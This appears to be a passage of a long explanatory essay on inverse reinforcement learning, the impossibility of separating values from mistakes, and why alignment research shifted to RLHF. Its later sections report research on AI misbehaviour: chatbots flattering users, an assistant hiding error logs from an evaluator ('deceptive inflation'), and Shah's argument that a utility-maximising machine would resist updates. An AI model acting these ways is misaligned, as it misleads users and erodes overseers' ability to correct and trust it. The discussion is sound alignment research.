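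A single set of weights matched about 81 per cent of each traveller's choices on average, but it put almost all of the weight on comfort. It would be surprising if Swiss travellers cared so little about time and money. The researchers suggest that the likely cause was their definition of comfort, which treated a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where neither route was better on both counts, the model could rank either one as more comfortable, so "comfort" could stand for whatever best predicted the choices, including a lower price.

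The results were more believable when the researchers divided the travellers into three groups with separate weights, which raised the agreement to 84.5 per cent. About 262 people mainly valued comfort, 88 time and 38 low cost. The model had no information about why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that valued time, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the low-cost group, compared with 8 per cent overall, though that is only about six people. This is modest evidence that the weights reflect something real about the travellers. However, the choices were survey answers, and people may choose differently when they are paying for the ticket.

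### Forecasts that an experiment could contradict

Rawat and Rust compare economists' forecasts about untried policies to crash tests run on a computer. *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022), the Danish car-tax study, uses nearly 39 million observations of people keeping, buying and selling cars. Its model fitted these data well and predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would put more cars on Danish roads, but that the cars would be newer and people would drive them less. These predictions are simulations, and a good fit under the old taxes is limited evidence about behaviour under new ones.

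A randomised experiment allows a stricter test. Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe an example from 1985, when the economist Wise used data from an experiment that helped a randomly chosen group of families with their rent. Wise fitted a model of housing demand only to the families who received no help, used it to forecast the effect of the subsidy and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Todd and Wolpin know of nobody else who tried this approach until they did two decades later.

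Wolpin and Todd (2006) used PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school, to test their model of parents' decisions about schooling and having more children. According to an earlier version of the study, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, they fitted the model to families in the control group and to families in the group that would be paid, before the payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, yet the model's predictions of the programme's effects tracked the effects the experiment measured.

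Such a forecast is possible because a subsidy changes a trade-off that families without one already face. A child who goes to school gives up wages, so parents' decisions at different wage levels show how much money they will forgo for a year of schooling.

This is stronger support than a high match rate on familiar roads, because the model's preferences still gave good predictions after the families' circumstances changed. It also shows that an experiment can expose wrong assumptions about preferences. If parents had ignored the payments, Wolpin and Todd would have had to change either the preferences in their model or its account of how parents act on them.

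### Clicks that people do not endorse

Social media companies also have enormous records of everyday choices. A site that selects posts by how likely each user is to click, reply or share treats engagement as a measure of what users want. This is close to assuming that users are Boltzmann-rational.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm selected more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, and said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they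 wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but users might have seen more tweets that agreed with their own views.

The users' answers are not a perfect record of their values either. Someone may claim to want serious news because it sounds respectable, and then miss the gossip when it disappears. But the users' answers disagreed with their clicks, and a system that uses only clicks cannot detect this. It can predict a person's clicks accurately while filling the feed with posts the person would rather not see, much as an observer who overlooks temptation would keep buying Ana crisps.

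### Equal predictions and different advice

All planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy make the same predictions, so accurate predictions cannot show that a pair's reward function is what the person values, although poor predictions can show that the pair is wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking well without identifying what matters to them.

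The problem can arise even without any bias. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers who always chose the best route on a map based on Shanghai's road network. They used simulations because they did not yet have suitable records of real people making sequences of choices. One simulated driver gave no weight to saving fuel, a third to comfort and two-thirds to saving time. The inferred weights were about 15, 40 and 45 per cent respectively, but they produced the same routes, apart from ties. Ranking random pairs of routes by the inferred weights gave the correct order 95 per cent of the time.

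The mistake was possible because the faster roads on this map also tended to use less fuel. It would matter if the driver bought a car that used much more fuel at high speed, because the two sets of weights could then favour different routes. A test with such a car would reveal the error, just as a locked kitchen door can reveal which reward function is Ana's.

A bias that stays the same when circumstances change is harder to detect. Suppose a Mexican family gives up 800 pesos in wages if a child spends a year in school. One explanation is that the parents correctly value the year at 600 pesos. Another is that the year is worth 1,200 pesos to the family, but the parents give its later benefits only half their proper weight because they find it hard to resist money now. Both explanations predict that the child will work if there is no subsidy and go to school if the subsidy is more than 200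 pesos. They make the same predictions for every wage and subsidy, so even forecasting the experiment perfectly would not show which is correct.

The two explanations imply different policies. If only the family's own wishes counted, the first would favour giving the family cash and letting it choose, because a year of school costs 200 more than it is worth to the family. Under the second, a subsidy would help the family get something worth 400 more than it costs. A researcher could look for families who ask in advance for payments that depend on attendance, since people who expect to be tempted may want to limit their own choices. But such requests would be evidence of a mistake only if the researcher assumed that the earlier decision reflects what the family really wants. Economists make the same kind of normative assumption when they discard some choices as unreliable guides to welfare.

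How much this matters depends on the task. Drivers on a regular commute repeat the same choice many times, quickly learn whether a route was good, and have little reason to choose a road they will regret. Their routes are probably a fair guide to what they want, even if some of the numbers in Google's reward function are really corrections to the map. Clicks on posts that provoke anger may be a poorer guide, because people may want to avoid the anger that makes them click. Schooling decisions pose another difficulty because parents make them only a few times and may wait decades to find out whether they chose well.

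## Why alignment researchers turned to other methods

After about 2017, IRL lost its place as the main plan for giving AI systems human values, though engineers and economists never abandoned it and theorists still study it. Stuart Russell, who helped define the problem in 2000, worked with Abdel Sadek and colleagues on their 2026 theorems about people who are still learning what they like. If alignment researchers left because of Mindermann and Armstrong's proof, whether they were right to leave depends mostly on what the proof shows. If they left for other reasons, a way around the proof would not have been enough to keep them.

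### How far IRL fell

In early 2019, a notice for a Cambridge University reading group, *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), described learning all of human values and giving them to an AI to maximise as the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety. It added that, for anyone who expected AI to pursue long-term goals, this was almost the only way to solve the problem. The group was meeting to discuss a series of essays by Shah and others that argued against the agenda. The last essay had come out ten days earlier.

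By 2025 most of the effort was on other methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model by optimising its outputs, as RLHF does. The review's website has a single entry, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, for work that grew out of cooperative IRL. It lists five pieces of research, one of which is a method for helping people without inferring their rewards. Armstrong, Dragan and Shah, who all used to work on inferring goals from behaviour, are listed under iterative alignment, although Dragan is also listed under assistance games.

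These figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Much of the work they counted also makes commercial products more useful, so not all of the 500 people considered IRL and rejected it.

No count of papers shows how steeply alignment research on IRL declined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers papers at machine-learning venues, which leaves out the preprints and blog posts where alignment researchers held much of their debate about IRL. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, groups papers by their citations. One of its three areas, reward learning, includes both IRL and RLHF, so its growth could hide a shift from one to the other. The best evidence is how researchers classify the field. In *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt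 2025*, a researcher at the Berkeley centre where Shah once worked lists IRL as one example of value learning, alongside RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

### The order of events

Doubts about the plan predate the theorem. In 2015 Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano thought the problem was wide open even in this form. The table does not mark which entries are mistakes, and describing how people fall short of their goals seemed to Christiano no easier than describing all of their behaviour. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might well be reproductive success, rather than the goals researchers want to infer. Cognitive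 scientists might even find that the question has no well-defined answer.

The researcher in Christiano's argument is in almost the same position as the observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof. But Christiano didn't prove his claim, and he still recommended more research on IRL, with closer attention to how people make mistakes.

In mid-2017, Christiano and colleagues published the first paper on RLHF with deep neural networks. Mindermann and Armstrong posted their theorem about six months later, so it cannot have prompted RLHF, the method that did most to replace IRL. Christiano's earlier doubts may have prompted it, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

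In November 2018, while Shah's series was running (late 2018 to February 2019), *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* set out a rival programme, in which a machine learns a reward function from its user's feedback and then optimises it. It aimed to build agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". This changed the goal as well as the method, because what a user intends by a request is much less than everything that people value.

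Language models came next, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit an approach similar in spirit to IRL with getting them to follow instructions, citing the 2017 paper and work from 2020 and 2022. Shah had already been arguing against ambitious value learning for several years when chatbots made RLHF famous.

### What IRL needs in practice

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans described several ways IRL could go wrong outside the laboratory, but still called it a promising way to learn human values. Evans had also worked on a program that inferred preferences from walks past doughnut shops.

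Standard IRL starts with a model of how the environment works and a record of states and actions. When someone parks a car, sensors and a simulator can supply both. A film of two pilots is much harder to use because it skips forward in time and small movements of the controls are easy to miss. If somebody attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex, the system has to determine whether the blow was a choice that reveals the pilot's values. AI systems are much better at recognising a punch on film than they were in 2017, but recognising a punch doesn't establish whether the pilot chose to throw it.

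The observer also has to know what else the person could have done. If Ana can't reach the fruit on the top shelf but the observer thinks she can, her failure to take it will look like dislike.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. To test one candidate reward function, the observer has to work out how a person with those rewards would behave, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Researchers usually use approximations, which can lose a lot of accuracy, as the network in Shah and colleagues' experiment did. RLHF skips this step when it fits a reward function, because people compare finished outputs.

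Behavior also depends on what the person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may look like a person who enjoys walking. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Steinhardt and Evans also mention that an observer could mistake a person who keeps forgetting a password for someone who likes resetting it.

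In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work carries a penalty of 1, and the observer has to infer how much finishing is worth to the person. An observer who allows only for random mistakes is very confident after six days that it is worth less than 1. When the person then does the work, this observer attributes the whole episode to random mistakes and returns to roughly its original estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care about finishing.

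Long-term plans are even harder to infer. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, so it predicts better than a model that has the right goal but gets two days wrong because of small errors. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the way a person works might reveal the goal, since someone preparing for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for pleasure. But they point out that language researchers had wrongly expected models based on grammar to predict text better than models that ignored it.

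The records that would help are hard to get. Internet companies have short snapshots of a great many people and years of online behaviour for some. They might know that a student read the course notes every evening, but not that the student passed the exam and got an internship as a result. *Data for IRL*, a summary of one researcher's summer project, shows how much one missing fact can matter. A person fetches a key from one corner of a room and uses it to open a chest in another. If the data does not record whether the person is holding the key, maximum-entropy IRL infers that something along the path must be rewarding. According to the summary, the question of what data IRL needs has been widely neglected, except in Steinhardt and Evans's essay.

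For many tasks there are no demonstrations to record, because people cannot do them. In an interview with Shah, Filan pointed out that nobody gets good video-conferencing software by first demonstrating how to relay pictures and sound. Shah replied that the machine would learn what people care about by watching their ordinary lives, so it would not need a demonstration of every task. But Shah agreed that this would reveal little about how to design a city. For that, the machine would have to read about cities, survey the future residents and check its plans with the user. Filan suggested that perhaps a fifth of what it learned would come from watching people attempt the task, but Shah had imagined much less.

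Most of these difficulties don't arise for the observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof, who knows the environment and the person's entire policy. The difficulties would have given researchers a reason to look for other methods even without an impossibility proof.

### Shah's change of mind

Shah has given the fullest account of why someone who worked on IRL for alignment lost faith in it. When Shah joined the Berkeley centre in 2017, a short argument seemed to justify ambitious value learning. People will not be able to exploit a machine much more intelligent than they are. A machine that nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is the only part of the machine that people can influence, and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous. So people have to get the function right, and the natural way to do that is to infer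 it from human behaviour.

By early 2019 Shah had concluded that the second step does not help predict which machines people will build, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. This objection has much the same form as Theorem 1, in which any behaviour fits any goal. People might build machines that pursue a fixed goal, which Shah thought would be dangerous. But they could also build machines that follow human norms, or that try to help and leave people in control. Neither kind needs a complete account of human values before it starts.

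A second reason, recorded in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), is that such an account would go out of date. Shah's example is a future in which people can copy themselves as software. Most people today think everyone should have an equal vote, but under that rule one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. People have never had to think about this, so their present behaviour doesn't show what they would want. Perry suggested updating the utility function as people changed. Shah answered that a machine maximising today's version would have a reason to prevent the update, and might already have started plans that nobody could reverse. Shah thought keeping the machine uncertain about the utility function might help, but came to suspect that all of these repairs were patches on a "fundamentally flawed paradigm".

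The theorem matters little in this account. Shah told Perry that people work out what others want all the time, so some simple set of assumptions must be enough to infer preferences. One such assumption might be that people act nearly optimally when the consequences are obvious. In 2019, after giving up on ambitious value learning, Shah still expected the impossibility result to be a problem only in theory.

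Shah was less sure why people are so good at this. In the comments on Shah's November 2018 essay, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, one reader imagined two business owners, one maximising profit and the other "anti-optimising" for negative profit. The reader could not have told them apart and doubted that they really differed. Shah said that the second description would seem false because people usually pursue what they want, but could not explain where that confidence comes from. Another commenter proposed that people use their own minds to model everyone else's. Shah gave Perry much the same explanation, and added that people from another culture are harder to interpret. For example, Americans often have trouble understanding Indian families' expectations.

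Shah told Perry that research Shah had done on biases was part of the reason for becoming less optimistic, and that its results were somewhere in the middle, "maybe more on the negative side". By 2020 Shah would not bet that the paper would matter at all for aligning very capable AI.

This testimony deserves a good deal of trust because Shah gave it at the time, repeated it for two years with little change, and had nothing to gain from playing down a paper on which Shah was lead author. But Shah had been in the field for only about 16 months when Perry's interview came out and could not report first-hand why older colleagues had moved on. Shah thought, but was not sure, that most people working on the main alternatives would also reject inferring a utility function and optimising it for the long term. Readers of Shah's essays may also have given the theorem more weight than Shah did, since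 the essays present it as one of the main obstacles.

### Others who weighed it differently

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (January 2020), in which he tries to report other people's views fairly, lists the difficulty of separating values from beliefs and planning first among the reasons researchers had thought value learning very hard, and says nobody has a clear way to separate them. The review also notes that nobody had proved simplicity to be useless, a point on which Mindermann and Armstrong offered a conjecture rather than a proof.

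A commenter called Erik gave a similar reason under *Data for IRL*. People plan poorly and know less than the AI, and Erik regarded these as central obstacles that might be extremely hard to overcome. Context-dependent values did not seem crucial to Erik. Erik was also sceptical because other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons, would probably work better for anyone who wanted to learn a reward function at all.

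Armstrong took the theorem seriously but kept trying to infer preferences. Since behaviour was not enough, Armstrong proposed extracting partial preferences from people's mental models and combining them into one utility function, with rules for resolving conflicts. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* mentions an objection unrelated to the impossibility result, which is that the plan requires researchers to solve many hard problems explicitly, whereas most progress in machine learning has come from using more computing power. The same objection applies to any version of IRL that depends on a carefully written model of human psychology.

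Others also continued this work. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a plan to understand human preferences well enough to write down a principled way of modelling them, including people's preferences about how a machine should model them. The post calls this mostly parallel to ambitious value learning and argues that solving the problem before superintelligence arrives would avoid the delays that safety measures would otherwise cause.

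Russell's approach is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. *Future directions* explains why this does not remove the original problem. Once the machine has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, and that average is a single function that may be wrong. But Shah saw advantages in the approach, because people would not need to specify everything in advance. In the interview with Filan, Shah praised assistance games as a crisp account of what being helpful means. Shah's preferred new goal therefore owed a lot to cooperative IRL.

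Shah did not want researchers to drop IRL either. A household robot has to respect many preferences that nobody would think to write down, such as not breaking vases, and Shah thought IRL could be a good tool for learning them. Shah also thought IRL might be able to learn how people want a machine to interpret their wishes, and that this was worth trying at some point.

### Refutation, a better rival or a new goal

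The impossibility theorem explains the least about why researchers turned to other methods. It came after RLHF, one of its two authors kept working on human values, and the researcher who described their own move in most detail did not expect the theorem to matter in practice. There is more support for the explanation that nobody knew how to separate people's goals from their mistakes and that progress was slow. Christiano made that point in 2015, and versions of it appear in Shah's interviews and Erik's comment. It is a good reason to try something else, but unlike a proof, it could be overturned by later progress.

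The success of RLHF explains how large the shift became better than why it began. Shah had changed course by the end of 2018, before companies used RLHF to turn language models into assistants. Shah had also come to expect that richer data, such as demonstrations that people had ranked from worse to better, would help more than a cleverer model of human bias. Once companies were using RLHF to build assistants, they had a commercial reason to hire hundreds of people to work on it, whatever those people thought about inferring values from behaviour.

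A change of goal fits the early evidence best, because it explains why Shah turned to other methods despite thinking the theorem could be overcome. The difficulty of the old goal probably contributed to the change, since a hard plan looks worse once there are alternatives. Shah recalled that ambitious value learning had once seemed hard but not hopeless, and had also seemed to be the only option. But a better algorithm would not have brought Shah back. Shah told Perry that IRL might one day match people's skill at reading one another, and that even then it would not be safe to optimise the result into the far future.

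## Whether the methods that replaced it avoid the problem

Like IRL, RLHF infers a reward function from human choices. An evaluator sees two answers from a language model, or two recordings of a robot, and picks the better one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the usual assumption about that choice as

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[G(A) − G(B)])),

where G is the total reward of everything that happens in A or in B. This is the same Boltzmann formula for two options that applied to Ana's snacks. Lang and colleagues describe RLHF and IRL as special cases of one framework. They add that Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies here too, so nobody can learn how evaluators choose along with what they value unless they make further assumptions.

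### How an evaluator's bias enters the reward

RLHF removes one kind of ambiguity. If evaluators see everything that happened and the formula correctly describes their choices, unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

A systematic error, however, becomes part of the fitted reward. Suppose that an evaluator would, on reflection, value a correct answer 1 unit more than a false one that agrees with the user, but that agreement is pleasant to read and adds 2 units to the false answer's appeal. With β = 1, the evaluator picks the false answer 73 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward function favours it by 1 unit. As with Ana's temptation, more comparisons make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

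Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training then does with such a reward. Developers usually reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving far from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under that trade-off gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(η·r(y)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the model agrees with a certain misconception 30 per cent of the time before training, and the reward favours agreement by 1. With η = 1 it will agree 54 per cent of the time, and with η = 3, 90 per cent. If it agreed only 1 per cent of the time at the start, the figures are 3 and 17 per cent, so a model that is already sure of the facts changes much less.

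Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light training, the average log-odds of evaluators preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one determine the direction of the change, so counting how often evaluators favour agreement is not enough to predict it. Suppose evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction, although evaluators favoured agreement in most pairs.

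To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess to each and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, as predicted, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common as the number of answers grew. On the rest, where the correcting answers scored higher, it made agreement rarer.

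Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with one. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. Using the penalty also means judging that evaluators who favour agreement are mistaken. The evaluators' comparisons could not show this, since people who sincerely valued agreement above truth would produce the same data.

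### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator with no such bias can still be misled. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and colleagues analyse this problem with an example in which an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log.

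Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, and not trying is worth 0. A blank log means the assistant either didn't try or hid a failure. Given a blank log, a trusting evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent and a suspicious one puts it at 90 per cent, so the trusting evaluator values the outcome at −0.3 and the suspicious one at −2.7.

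| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to a trusting evaluator | Value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Installs and shows any error | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | −1 | 0.35 | −0.85 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF favours hiding errors, the worst of the three policies. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. With the suspicious evaluator, RLHF favours needlessly attempting the installation, because a blank log would look bad. They call this overjustification. Suppose that each course of events produces one fixed observation and that the truly best policy is not also best according to RLHF. They prove that any policy that is best according to RLHF but not in reality must then show at least one of these failures.

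Could designers correct for this if they knew what the evaluator believed? Only partly. In the example, knowing the trusting evaluator's 10 per cent gives one equation for two unknowns:

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of skipping) = −0.3.

The true values, −3 and 0, satisfy it. So do 6 and −1, which would make hiding failures a good idea. Lang and colleagues characterise this remaining ambiguity in general and show that it vanishes in some problems. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it three times, once by luck. Lang and colleagues also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small enough error about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is a better guarantee than IRL has when the discount factor is slightly wrong.

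Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. If Rᵢ is how much the evaluator likes feature i, then

true value = Σ (actual amount of feature i) × Rᵢ,

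evaluator's score = Σ (amount of feature i that the evaluator believes is there) × Rᵢ.

Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 1 to a program that works but has a hole she hasn't noticed. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores are compatible with any value for holes, including a positive one. But if she then spots a hole in another working program and scores that program −4, a hole must be worth −5 to her, so by her own values the first program should also have scored −4.

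Lang and Forré call the general condition completeness. It holds if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed she was seeing. She can be wrong about many individual programs as long as her beliefs together cover the possibilities. Prior knowledge about her values can make up for some missing combinations.

The designers still have to know what she noticed, and something other than her has to find the hole in the first program. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of her beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model but haven't tried it. The approach also assumes that the evaluator's scores follow from her values once her beliefs are known, so it would not help with someone who recognizes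 that an answer is flattering and picks it anyway.

### Flattery in deployed chatbots

The theory predicts that chatbots trained on human approval will tell people what they like to hear, at least on some subjects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models that have since been superseded. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. When statements described harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it 47 per cent of the time.

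In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends, than those who got a version without flattery. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would therefore teach it to flatter.

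Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or updating a belief. Their ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who consulted it moved away from that leaning on average, and did better on questions with a correct answer, apparently because the useful information outweighed the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, users found it less useful and enjoyable. The ordinary version was about as flattering as the average of 54 other models, and newer models were not clearly worse than older ones.

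The two studies agree more than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared typical flattery with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of it with the typical amount. People may like a moderate amount, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that chatbots may already be near the level users like best. If so, approval ratings will not increase flattery without limit, but they won't remove it either. Evaluators also can't correct flattery they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants who worked with a more flattering and a less flattering chatbot could not tell the two styles apart.

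Averages can also hide rare and serious cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers conversations, far from typical, in which users' delusions escalated. In these conversations, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user.

Biased feedback causes at least some of this flattery, though some may also come from the text that models learn from before any human feedback. Shapira and colleagues found that a model agreed with users' errors more often after RLHF than before it. They also cite earlier work in which evaluators favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

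### What the newer methods changed

RLHF has the same gap in its theory as IRL, but the gap matters less. An evaluator can compare two plans for a city without being able to design one, so developers can get evidence about tasks that nobody could demonstrate. Developers can also choose when to ask, and look for situations where people make fewer mistakes, such as Ana's Sunday-morning planning. They still need a model of the remaining mistakes.

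Developers can also respond to a mistake after it appears. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Users' approval had helped cause this kind of problem, so the company had to rely on some other judgement to recognise it. This kind of repair works for faults that people can see and dislike, but it helps much less with a hidden error message.

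The penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour limits the damage from a wrong reward, whereas ambitious value learning had no such limit. The penalty also reduces how much the model gains from the parts of the reward that are right.

For some tasks, a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply the reward, so developers do not need evaluators' opinions. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in such a reward as a fault in its specification. These rewards avoid the need to infer preferences only where correctness is all that matters, because a program can pass every test and still do something its user would hate.

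### Shared judgements learned from text

Armstrong hoped that a machine could use the same assumptions people use to interpret one another, but someone would first have had to extract them. Language models may already have learned many of these assumptions, because they are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain, excuse and regret what they did.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes had something to do with the choice, not that the student wanted a name near the start of the alphabet. An ordinary preference model does not distinguish plausible motives from implausible ones. Language models gave sensible reasons when Wojtowicz and colleagues asked them to explain choices in words. Training on comparisons makes no special use of this knowledge,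 because it adjusts the model's parameters in whatever way fits the choices.

In their method, a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers locate each dimension within the 4,096 numbers that represent an option, and let the preference model use only those dimensions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this predicted new choices better than using random dimensions. Participants could also read, in plain words, what the system had inferred from each choice and correct it. Their corrections improved the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles of themselves.

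This is progress on deciding which motives to consider, but it does little to account for mistakes. The method still uses the Boltzmann formula, so if Ana gave in to temptation, it would describe her as someone who likes salty snacks. She could cross out that description, but temptation may affect her corrections too.

Language models can also help infer preferences from actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what a person might prefer and estimates how likely each preference makes the observed actions. The method then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. The language model replaces the planner that researchers had to write for earlier programs.

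That planner may assume people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked several leading models to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices that maximise expected winnings than to the choices people made. But when the models inferred preferences from other people's choices, their inferences correlated closely with those of humans, who also tend to assume that others are rational. The models had apparently learned how people explain behaviour better than how people behave. Newer models may predict choices more accurately, but explaining behaviour as people do would still be different from predicting it.

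This only partly serves Armstrong's purpose, because the models seem to contain people's shared errors as well as their shared normative assumptions. A machine that overestimates Ana's rationality will conclude that she likes crisps, as many of her friends might. A language model can probably recognise the lapses that people commonly recognise, such as those involving alcohol or procrastination, but more text of the same kind is unlikely to help it recognise those that people commonly miss.

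### Writing values down

Developers can also state what they want a model to value in a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave and which considerations should take priority. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its comparisons replace some or all of those made by human evaluators in training. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for feedback from explicit rules, because such feedback need not inherit evaluators' biases.

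Ana's behaviour does not show whether her craving or her plan to eat better should take priority. A document can settle this if it includes an instruction for an assistant to give more weight to what users would endorse on reflection. This is a normative assumption that people make openly and can defend or revise. Similarly, a rule against agreeing with false claims supplies the judgement missing from the evaluators' comparisons.

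But the assistant still has to apply the document to particular cases. Suppose the document tells it to respect users' choices and care about their wellbeing, and Ana orders six bags of crisps. She may be planning a party, enjoying a harmless pleasure or giving in to something she has asked for help with. The document cannot list every case, so the assistant must infer what she wants from what she says and does. This is still the problem of inferring preferences, but it is smaller because the assistant can ask her and has guidance on what to do when it isn't sure.

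Written principles also need interpretation. People may write principles that sound admirable and then dislike the results, or leave out something so obvious to them that they didn't think to state it. A language model fills these gaps using the shared judgements it has learned from text. If a second model checks the first one's compliance, that second model probably relies on much the same judgements, so the two can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the principles would reject.

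### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Some researchers now describe the training of language models as a form of IRL. The state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and only the reward is missing. This avoids an old practical problem with IRL, the need to model an unknown environment, because adding a word just makes the text one word longer. Human-written answers can serve as demonstrations. The standard procedure is to look for a reward function that scores them above the model's own answers, train the model to earn more of that reward, and repeat both steps until the difference is small.

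Demonstrations can replace comparisons where good examples are plentiful, but this version of IRL assumes that the writers were competent. If most of them flattered the reader, the inferred reward would favour flattery. Text also rarely records what its writer knew or was trying to achieve, so it gives the observer less than the complete behavioural record assumed in the impossibility theorem.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the reward function for a different reason. RLHF and related methods build a developer's standards into the model's own weights, where they are hard to inspect and can't be reused in the next model. Malomgré and Simoens propose learning a separate reward model from expert data alone, which would score situations high if they resemble the experts' and low otherwise. Automated testers would search it for faults, people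 would approve the repairs, and developers could reuse it.

This revives an old argument for IRL, that a reward function is a compact and portable description of a task. The paper is a proposal, illustrated with a toy example. It doesn't solve the problem of human error, because a mistake the experts share would earn a high score. The people who choose the data and approve the repairs would have to catch it, so the normative assumptions would come from them. A reward model they can inspect would at least give them a better chance of catching such mistakes.

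### Helping someone build a house

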